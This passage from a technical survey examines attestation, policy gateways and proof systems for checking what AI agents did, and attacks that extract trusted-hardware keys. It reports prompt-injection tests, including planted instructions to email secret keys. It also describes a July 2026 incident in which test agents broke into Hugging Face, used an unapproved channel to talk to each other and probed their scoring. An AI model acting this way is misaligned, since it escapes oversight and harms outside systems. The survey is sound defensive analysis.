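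An agent in this design has no network connection of its own, so every tool call and every message to another agent must go through the policy engine, which allows or refuses each one and logs the decision. This comes closer to Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor than a check inside the harness does, because the agent cannot alter the engine's memory or bypass the engine.

Measuring everything for each task would take too long, so Omega measures only what is new. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation:

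1. **Once per user.** The user sends a nonce and receives a hardware-signed report on the platform. The report also covers a hash of the GPU's own report and a public key. The user and Omega use this key to set up encryption.
2. **Once per agent.** Omega measures the agent's code, model and policy, and stores the results in protected memory.
3. **For every task.** Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce, and sends the user a report.

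In tests by Bodea and colleagues, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. A first task would therefore need about 26 seconds of attestation, and a repeated task about 0.2 seconds because it reuses earlier measurements. A report on today's task may therefore include a measurement of the model from last week. The researchers assume that a component keeps behaving as its measurement implies, and do not try to defend against an attacker who compromises it after it is measured.

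They also used a program called the Tamarin Prover to prove mathematically that, if a user of the protocol accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that user's request, and nobody listening on the network learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that the connection to the store of approved agents is secure. It covers only the protocol, so the software that implements it could still have bugs.

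The researchers then compared Omega with three ways of running each agent separately. The agents used a small model with 8 billion parameters to do tasks on websites, and the times exclude measurement.

| Each agent in its own | Omega's time per step of a task | Omega's startup time | Omega's memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 36% longer | 3.3 times as long | 1.54 GiB more |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 7% longer | 65 times shorter | 5.7 times lower |
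| Confidential virtual machine | 5–20% shorter | 181 times shorter | 10.6 times lower |

Omega therefore has less overhead than the obvious design for a company that already needs confidential computing. A company that now uses containers would see a noticeable increase in overhead in return for the protection.

The policy engine took about 40 milliseconds per check, less than 2.5% of the time the model took to reply. To test it, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, including one to email a file of secret keys to an outsider and another to buy a second guitar whenever it bought one. Without a policy, 90% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type. None succeeded with a policy, although stopping altered money transfers relied on the user refusing to confirm them. The researchers wrote a policy for each type of attack and used simulated tools,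 so the test gives little evidence about attacks that a policy's author did not foresee.

The policy blocked the harmful calls, but the malicious text still misled the agents. Without malicious text, one model made the correct tool call in 99% of the tasks. Malicious text reduced this to 71%, and the policy raised it only to 81%. For a smaller model, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%.

The tested prototype also lacked the privilege levels and measured startup that the design depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to running times. Their argument about speed is sound, but no test has yet shown whether a hostile agent could break through to the policy engine.

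Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as the defence against a model with a hidden back door. Attestation detects a swapped model, but not a back door that was already in the approved weights.

### Certificates for tool servers

Omega's protection ends when a request leaves the virtual machine, and many tools run on other companies' servers. Agents often reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its capabilities, which the agent's software cannot verify.

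Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, describe how a malicious server can exploit this. For example, MCP lets a server send text to the agent's model for processing, labeled as if the user had written it. The three host programs they examined did not show the user where such text came from. When an agent uses several servers, an answer from one can also lead the agent to send another server's data to the wrong place.

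Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, makes four changes:

- A certificate authority signs the list of what each server may do.
- Every message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a nonce, so that attackers cannot forge or replay it.
- Text that comes from a server carries a label with its origin.
- The user has to approve any transfer of data from one server to another.

In AttestMCP, "attestation" refers to the signed certificate. A commercial operator gets one by proving control of a web domain, and an open-source developer by proving control of an account at a package registry. Nobody measures the server's code, so the certificate stays valid even if the operator later installs a malicious version. AttestMCP therefore belongs with the identity controls. Forough and colleagues include it in their survey of defences based on confidential computing, although Maloyan and Namiot's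 description of AttestMCP includes no TEE.

The extension may still prevent many attacks. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on agents built with three models that are now old, and AttestMCP reduced the attacks' success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the software had stored the certificate.

Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP cut the success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another from 61.3% to 8.7%. The 8.7% figure may reflect a stricter setting than most people would use. Elsewhere in the paper, it is the rate for a setting that forbids all transfers between servers, under which agents completed only 61.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 94.2%. With AttestMCP's default, where the user approves each transfer, the attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time and agents completed 87.4% of the tasks. Maloyan and Namiot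 also assume that users read every approval request carefully, and they did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to evade it.

Metere, who built the supercomputer launch gate, presents a similar extension in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026). It sets rules for which servers an agent may use, how sensitive the data involved may be, and which of a server's tools the agent may call. He developed it so that his company's agent could use Google's servers for email, calendars and files. A customer is unlikely to be able to measure the code on Google's machines, so limiting what the agent can request from them is a sensible alternative.

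### Authorisation, effect and replay in one record

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a record that an auditor could use to check whether an agent stayed within its permissions throughout a task, which a server's certificate does not show. The proposal is meant for regulated firms, which may have to show how an agent reached a result as well as what the result was.

Their record has three parts. The contract, *C*, sets out what the agent may do and until when. The trace, *T*, is a signed list of events. The replay context, *R*, holds what an auditor needs to repeat the task, such as the versions of the software and the answers that tools gave. A checking program accepts the record if it is well formed and passes five tests. For the invoice agent's payment of 1,240 euros, the tests would be:

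- **Start.** The company had issued a valid contract for this task and had not revoked it.
- **Scope.** A gateway had signed an approval, and the approval covers this payment.
- **Refusals.** No recorded effect follows from a request that the gateway refused.
- **History.** Each event contains the hash of the one before it, and the signatures are valid.
- **Replay.** The hashes in the events match the saved software versions and inputs.

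During a replay, the software reads the saved tool answers instead of contacting the tools again, so the auditor can repeat the invoice task even if the supplier has since changed its web page.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often the checking program can accept a record when something went wrong. In simplified form, the probability is at most

*δ* + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃.

Here *δ* is the negligible chance that an attacker forges a signature or breaks the hash function. The other terms are the chances that an effect is missing from the trace (*ε*₁), that the task used an undeclared input (*ε*₂) and that the recorder's clock ran backwards (*ε*₃). These depend on how the company runs its system. If one task in a thousand includes an unrecorded payment, *ε*₁ is at least 0.001, however strong the cryptography is.

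To keep *ε*₁ small, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the power to act. For the invoice agent, this component would hold the only copy of the bank credential. Before each payment, it would have to send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed confirmation.

The design does not protect the component that makes payments. If the fraudster's library runs there, it can record a payment of 1,240 euros, wait for the confirmation and then tell the bank to pay 49,000. The record would still pass all five tests. Rhodes and Kang use no trusted hardware and assume nobody has compromised the gateway's or recorder's key. They present their method as an addition to TEEs, which would be a natural place to run these components. An attested program can still take an unauthorised series of actions, which their record is designed to reveal.

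In a test on one computer, the method added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. This made a minimal task 66% slower but a batch of 50 parallel tasks only 4% slower. A typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes, and the saved inputs could take up 10 to 100 times as much. Rhodes and Kang also altered traces and simulated actions that bypassed the gateway, with 10,000 trials of each. The checking program rejected all of them. They acknowledge that this result was guaranteed, because each altered record broke one of the five rules. They also state that a contract that permits harmful actions produces valid proofs of them.

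### A policy gateway inside a TEE

Confidential MCP runs this kind of gateway on trusted hardware. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) argues that the new version of MCP, released on 28 July, makes such evidence more useful. An agent's successive requests can now go to different copies of a server, so no component is guaranteed to have a record of the whole exchange. He therefore wants the evidence to accompany each call.

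The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which runs in a TEE such as SEV-SNP or TDX. The gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. The processor's attestation covers a hash of the policy, so a verifier can detect whether someone substituted a weaker policy. According to the project page, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the signed claim includes the start, end and length of the chain, so the chain would no longer match the claim if someone deleted the last few entries. In the ATI log, such a deletion could go undetected.

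If the invoice agent's altered library sent a request for 49,000 euros through this gateway, the gateway would refuse it, and the cloud provider could not tamper with the refusal. But the agent is outside the measured gateway, so the claim does not show which harness sent the request. It also does not cover a payment that the library sends to the bank by another route. The company still needs to block other routes and keep the bank credential away from the agent.

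Attestation doesn't cover the tool server either. Siddique writes that extending it to the server is a later phase of the project. He also points out that attestation can't show that a policy is correct. If the company misspells the payment tool's name in the rule that limits payments, the attested hash will be the hash of the faulty rule.

The gateway currently signs one claim per session unless the company configures it to sign one per call. It can also run without special hardware, but the customer then receives a record in the same format without a processor's attestation. Siddique describes the software as a preview for developers. Its verifier has accepted genuine evidence from an AMD machine at Microsoft and an Intel machine at Google, but he reports no attack or speed tests.

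### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

Proof-of-Guardrail, Omega and Confidential MCP all produce signed evidence, but a bank that dealt with many companies would not want to write a separate verifier for each system. TRACE, the format Confidential MCP uses for its claims, is meant to become a standard for such records. The project page, *TRACE v0.1*, has a sample record that describes a payments agent. The table lists the record's main fields and what a verifier needs before relying on each one.

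| Field | Content in the sample | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE identifier | Trust in whoever issued it |
| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | Evidence that the machine serving the model loaded those weights |
| Runtime | Processor type and measurement | A reference value |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, with a note that they were enforced | The rules themselves |
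| Data class | The word "confidential" | Trust in whoever classified the data |
| Tool transcript | One hash and the number of calls, three | The transcript |
| Build provenance | SLSA level, build service and hash | Trust in the build service |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and verdict | Trust in that verifier |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | Other people who monitor the log |

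The record also contains the time of issue and a public key. Of these values, the processor attests only to the runtime measurement and to data that the measured software passes to it for inclusion. The rest is only as reliable as the software or organisation that supplied it. The clearest example is the model field, which in the sample contains a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that uses such a model through its developer's online service never receives the weights, so it cannot compute the hash and has to copy it from another source.

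TRACE reuses existing standards where it can. Its outer format is the Entity Attestation Token, an IETF standard for signed claims about a device or program. SPIFFE supplies the identifier, SLSA supplies the build provenance, and an IETF design called SCITT supplies the public log. Another IETF draft defines the verifier's verdict, and existing formats for software inventories describe the model. This should make TRACE easier to adopt, because many companies already have tools for some of these parts.

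OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, launched the draft in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation. It named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi, as OPAQUE's partners in developing the format. The institute's announcement, *TII Announces Its Founding Role in TRACE* (2026), describes OPAQUE, AMD, Intel and the institute as founders but Microsoft as a supporter.

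Support from chip makers matters because a verifier cannot check a report without their keys and certificates. But AMD and Intel also sell the processors that TRACE records depend on. The move to the foundation means that OPAQUE no longer controls the format alone, but it is not evidence that the records are sound. According to the June draft, version 0.1, the format might still change in ways that break existing software.

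### The July 2026 incident

Publicity for these products overstates what the record contains. OPAQUE (2026) claimed in its launch announcement that a company could prove what its AI actually did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* likewise presents TRACE as a way to make AI agents "prove what they really did". The magazine also reports that OPAQUE connected TRACE with an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and that incident is a good test of the claim.

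In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports in August. According to METR, hundreds of agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. METR judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored.

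The agents were OpenAI's own, running in OpenAI's own test, and no outsider had planted instructions or replaced the software under them. If each agent had produced a TRACE record, the identifier would have been genuine, and the measurement and policy hash would have matched the approved values as long as the measured software was unaltered, yet the break-in could have happened in the same way.

The records might have let an investigator confirm afterwards which models, tools and rules OpenAI had deployed, including whether it had switched off any usual safeguards for the test, without relying only on OpenAI's account. If the records had also been in a public log, OpenAI could not have changed them later without detection.

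They would have been much weaker evidence of what the agents did. A tool transcript covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. Like a harness trace, it would omit what a script did after an approved call started it. It would also omit messages between agents, unless the network forced them through a component that recorded them. Omega's design would come closer to a full record because its agents have no network connection of their own, but that depends on isolation that its prototype did not yet include.

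A policy that blocked every route from the agents to Hugging Face could have prevented the attack if the software enforcing it had no exploitable gap. Attestation could have helped an outsider confirm that OpenAI had loaded such a policy, but it could not have confirmed that the isolation would hold against agents that were good at hacking, because software with an undiscovered flaw still produces a valid measurement.

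Hugging Face could not have used the records to protect itself either. A service can refuse requests from software that lacks an approved measurement, as the bank could with the invoice agent, but an attacker who breaks in through a flaw bypasses that check.

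## When trusted hardware fails, and checks that do not rely on it

A bank that accepts payments only from attested software depends on attackers not having the keys that sign attestation reports. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted such keys from Intel's server processors. From one generation of AMD's processors, they extracted the secret that the chip uses to derive its keys.

### What a stolen signing key allows

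Suppose a fraudster has the signing key of one AMD processor, and the bank's verifier sends a nonce. On an ordinary laptop, the fraudster writes a report containing the invoice agent's approved measurement and a hash of the nonce and a new public key, then signs it. The verifier traces the signature back to AMD, finds the measurement on its list and accepts the laptop as the invoice agent. Binding the report to the connection does not help, because the fraudster also has the private key for the new public key.

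A thief with a processor's key can vouch for any program to any verifier that accepts the processor, whereas a thief with the invoice agent's credential can impersonate only that agent. A service that releases model weights only to approved software, for example, would release them to an unprotected machine. The genuine agent would keep working normally, so its owner might not notice the theft.

### Attacks with physical access

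In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but identical data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, so they could infer secrets. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, far less than an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

On Intel machines, researchers extracted the key that all of a machine's SGX and TDX attestation depends on, even though Intel's status check rated the machine as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. With a stolen Intel key, they could also pass off another computer's GPU evidence as their own and run GPU workloads without protection.

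The attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). Needing kernel control is an obstacle for a visiting technician but not for an operator, who already has it.

Battering RAM, an attack from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven reports that the attack works on Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace, and suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives read and write access to memory protected by SGX, and that attackers can use it against attestation keys. Unlike TEE.fail, it works only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

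Intel and AMD both exclude such physical attacks from what their products promise to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

### An attack with software alone

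The attack on Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed, the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD designed the derivation to contain the damage from flawed firmware. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed *s*₂₅₅ and repeatedly computes

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ),

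where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware with security version *v* receives *s*ᵥ and uses it to derive its signing key. Suppose an attacker takes over version 5 and reads *s*₅. The attacker can calculate *s*₄ and sign as version 4, but would have to reverse the hash to sign as version 6. A verifier that requires version 6 or later is therefore safe.

With *s*₂₅₅, an attacker can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin obtained *s*₂₅₅ by exploiting two flaws, one in old firmware and one in how the chip protects the seed. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware. An administrator can rewrite the firmware through a server's remote management system.

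According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the first part of the attack relies on a legacy flaw that AMD fixed in 2021 and does not work on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the seed, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on this flaw.

That reply is unconvincing if the verifier distrusts the operator. The operator chooses which firmware to install, and Shen and Qin point out that the chip's permanent startup code cannot block the old version. Attestation was supposed to reveal the old version to the verifier, but an operator with the root seed can sign a report that falsely lists the newest one.

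| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Affected products | Access and cost | Makers' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel Xeon 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the kernel, under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Access to protected memory | Intel Xeon 3rd generation, AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under 50 euros | Physical attacks out of scope |
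| Milan seed extraction | Root seed for all of a chip's attestation keys | AMD EPYC 7003 | Control of the host and its firmware, no special equipment | No further action necessary |

### When the operator is under suspicion

If the company trusts its own staff but worries about an insider at its cloud provider, the two kinds of attack involve different people. A physical attack requires someone who can reach the server, which guards, cameras and locked racks can make difficult. An administrator could carry out the Milan attack from a desk and repeat it on many servers.

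If the bank suspects the company, it cannot rely on the company renting the agent's machine from a well-guarded cloud provider. The company could buy one server, extract its key in private, and forge reports for an agent running anywhere. The bank's verifier would accept the forgeries if it accepts reports from any genuine Intel or AMD processor.

BuilderNet, a system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that users do not have to trust its operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could still extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

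### Firmware updates and revocation

Hardware makers can fix many flaws with new firmware, and a verifier can then refuse machines without it. AMD issued new firmware for a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, and notes that a confidential virtual machine can confirm the fix through its attestation report. Makers sometimes also fix flaws they consider outside their threat model, as AMD did in late 2025 when it released updates for a flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

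Updates do less against the three attacks in the table. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Newer processors could vary the encrypted form each time they write data, as Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did. But that design supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. On Milan, an update does not restore security after a seed is stolen, because the attacker can also calculate the new firmware's key.

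If someone discovers that a key has leaked, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate. But a server owner who extracts the key has no reason to report it. A cautious bank could therefore refuse all Milan processors, though this would also reject many machines whose keys have not leaked.

Shen and Qin suggest deriving the keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would get a different key. AMD could then no longer publish several releases under one version number. They also recommend better protection for the part of the chip that stores the seed, which requires new hardware.

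### Evidence of where a machine stands

Because a physical attacker has to reach the server, a verifier can reduce the risk by accepting only servers in a guarded data centre. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's report with evidence from the server's TPM, a security chip that the cloud provider certifies as its own:

1. The TPM signs a record of what started on the server.
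2. The processor signs its usual report on the confidential virtual machine.
3. The verifier checks both signatures and compares measurements that appear in both records. If they match, the two records should come from the same server.

Without the third step, an attacker could combine genuine TPM evidence from a data centre with a report from a server at home. Rezabek and colleagues proved mathematically that their protocol prevents this under its assumptions. They built it for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. It does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measuring software after launch.

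The bank now has to trust the cloud provider as well as the chip maker. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a large provider, but it does not rule out an attack by a dishonest employee or by a provider acting on a government's orders.

The system in *TEE Anchor* needs no TPM. An organisation reads the unique ID of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. After the usual attestation, the verifier checks that the ID in the processor's evidence matches one of these certificates. A fraudster who extracts the key from their own server still fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate links that key to the ID of a processor the organisation has not certified. The organisation can also revoke its own certificates without waiting for the manufacturer.

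This check added about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel machines. According to *TEE Anchor*, obtaining the TPM evidence in *Proof of Cloud* takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may inspect machines in person.

The organisation must be one the verifier trusts. This rules out the invoice agent's own company if the bank suspects it, and a customer that runs a developer's model weights on its own servers.

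Proof of location also does little against the Milan attack. A cloud insider who extracts the seed of a processor in the data centre can sign forged reports that carry that processor's real ID, which is on the organisation's list. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attestation can detect known flaws in the hardware or firmware, but this assumption fails when a Milan seed is stolen, because the attacker can put any firmware version in the forged report.

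### Old state and side channels

An attacker who has no keys may still be able to restore an old state. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to pay up to 20,000 euros a day and saves the running total to disk. A cloud insider could shut down the virtual machine in the afternoon, restore the morning's copy of the disk and restart the machine. The measurement would still be correct, but the agent would have its full allowance again. Encrypting the disk does not help, because the old copy is genuine. The company can prevent this by having the bank keep the total, or by checking the saved total against a counter that the host cannot reset.

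An attacker can also undo recent changes to a virtual machine's memory. CacheWarp, one of the attacks Shen and Qin review, did this by exploiting a flaw in AMD's processors. AMD has issued updates for such flaws.

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. The hypervisor can observe both without reading the protected memory. On older AMD processors, it can also look for repetitions in the encrypted memory. Recent ones prevent this with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. TEE.fail got around this protection by observing the memory physically.

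Side channels reveal data without changing code, but if that data is the invoice agent's private key, the attacker can sign payments as the agent. Asad and colleagues warn that AMD's countermeasures reduce this risk without eliminating it.

### Re-running a recorded step

Anyone with the inputs and the program can check a calculation by repeating it on another machine. This works well for ordinary code. If the invoice agent's script totals.py reported a sum of 12,300 euros, the bank could run the same script on the same spreadsheet and compare the results. A different result could mean that the interpreter on the agent's machine was altered, but if the script itself is wrong, both runs will give the same wrong sum.

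The method also applies to the model's replies. Suppose the fraudster's altered library sends 49,000 euros and changes the log to show that the model requested this amount. An auditor who reruns the model on the recorded input will normally get a request for 1,240 euros, which suggests that someone altered the record or used a different model.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) combines re-running with agent certificates and a chained log. Each certificate names the agent's model and contains a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. If the agent acquires a new tool, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access until someone authorises the change. The log contains cryptographic commitments to inputs and outputs, and a verifier can re-run selected steps. If a tool's source code is private, however, the hash covers only the tool's public description, so the operator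 could replace the code without changing the hash.

A verifier does not have to repeat every step. If an agent deviates from its declared model in a fraction *ε* of steps, the chance that *n* randomly chosen steps include no deviation is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If all *n* checks succeed, the verifier can conclude with confidence 1 − *α* that

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

At 95% confidence, *ε* is at most about 3% after 100 successful checks and about 0.3% after 1,000. Rare fraud can still go undetected. If the attacker alters one step in 10,000, a random sample of 100 steps has only a 1% chance of including the altered one.

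The calculation also assumes that the verifier can recognise every deviation, which is hard with language models. Many services choose each word partly at random. Even without this randomness, different hardware or server loads can cause small rounding differences that occasionally change a word and then the rest of the reply. In Zhou's study of nine models from seven providers, consistency varied by a factor of 5.8.

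The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, so tampering can go unnoticed. Suppose an honest model's repeated replies differ 10% of the time, and tampering raises this to 15%. With a 5% risk of a false accusation, the verifier would need to repeat roughly 250 steps to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing only the amount and account number, instead of the full reply, would reduce harmless mismatches.

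Zhou also proves that if one agent's steps in a chain can't be verified, verification fails for every agent after it. The later agents may have processed their inputs correctly, but nobody can confirm where those inputs came from. A single agent has the same problem if its host can invent inputs. An altered harness could give the model a fake invoice for 49,000 euros and record it accurately, and repeating the run would then produce the same request.

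Re-running does not detect a hijacked agent either. If the recorded invoice contains hidden instructions, the model will probably obey them again.

Repeating a step takes about as much computation as running it the first time, so checking one step in a hundred adds about 1% to the total. This is practical for most agents if the verifier can use the same model. Once a provider withdraws the model, the check becomes impossible unless the verifier has the weights. The verifier also has to see the inputs, which may be confidential.

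### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let the bank check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the private data. The machine that runs the program also produces a short mathematical proof that the program gave the stated output for some hidden input. Forging a proof for a false output is computationally infeasible, even for someone who controls the whole machine.

The company could use this for its 5,000-euro check. Each payment request would include a proof that the approved program had compared the requested amount with the limit and accepted it. If the fraudster's library changed 1,240 to 49,000, it could not produce a valid proof for the new amount.

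The proof does not show whether the hidden input is true or what else the machine did. The fraudster could produce a correct proof for one payment and copy the company's contracts at the same time. Unlike a TEE, this method does not hide the data from the machine doing the work.

Zhou describes another limitation using BAID, a system that proves which program an agent runs. Connecting the agent to a new tool doesn't change its program, so the proof remains valid even though the agent can now do more.

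Checking a proof is fast. Zhou reports 13.8 milliseconds for a version of the system that uses one. Producing a proof usually takes far more work than the original calculation, because the prover has to express every operation in mathematical form. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as the calculation, a one-millisecond check would take a second to prove, and a model's ten-second reply would take almost three hours.

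Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore practical for small, fixed programs such as a payment check, but too slow for routine use with a large model. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, only that company could produce the proof.

### Proofs of calls to outside services

Many agents send most of their work to outside services, such as a model provider or a bank. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove what these services answered, even if the agent's host is dishonest. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

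In their system, VET, a public document describes the agent's configuration and the kind of proof that each of its parts must provide. For calls to private services, they recommend Web Proofs. An ordinary recording of an encrypted web session would not convince the bank, because the host has the session's keys and could invent the recording. With a Web Proof, a second party called a notary takes part:

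1. The host contacts the model provider, and the notary helps to set up the encrypted session so that the host cannot forge the provider's answer.
2. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
3. The host shows the bank the relevant parts of the exchange and keeps secrets such as its access key hidden.

The bank could require such a proof with each payment from the invoice agent, and the model provider would not have to change its servers. The proof would show that the named provider had returned a request for 1,240 euros in response to a particular prompt. If the altered library asked for 49,000 euros, the amount would not match the one in the proof.

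The proof does not show which model the provider ran. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services work as described and do not cooperate with the host. The bank also has to trust the notary. As with re-running, a hijacked agent would pass this check, because the model did request the fraudulent payment.

The overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call and depends on the length of the exchange, not the size of the model. This is practical for an agent that pays a few hundred invoices a day, but less so for one that makes thousands of calls an hour. For public data such as share prices, Grigor and colleagues found that a proxy in a TEE had less overhead and was often sufficient, although the verifier then depends on trusted hardware again. They combined both methods in a trading agent that produced proofs for each decision.

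A Web Proof covers only the exchange it records. It does not show what a script did on the host or whether the host has presented every exchange. A dishonest operator could ask the model ten times whether to pay an invoice and submit only the answer it prefers, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate individual outputs and leave preventing this kind of selection to future work.
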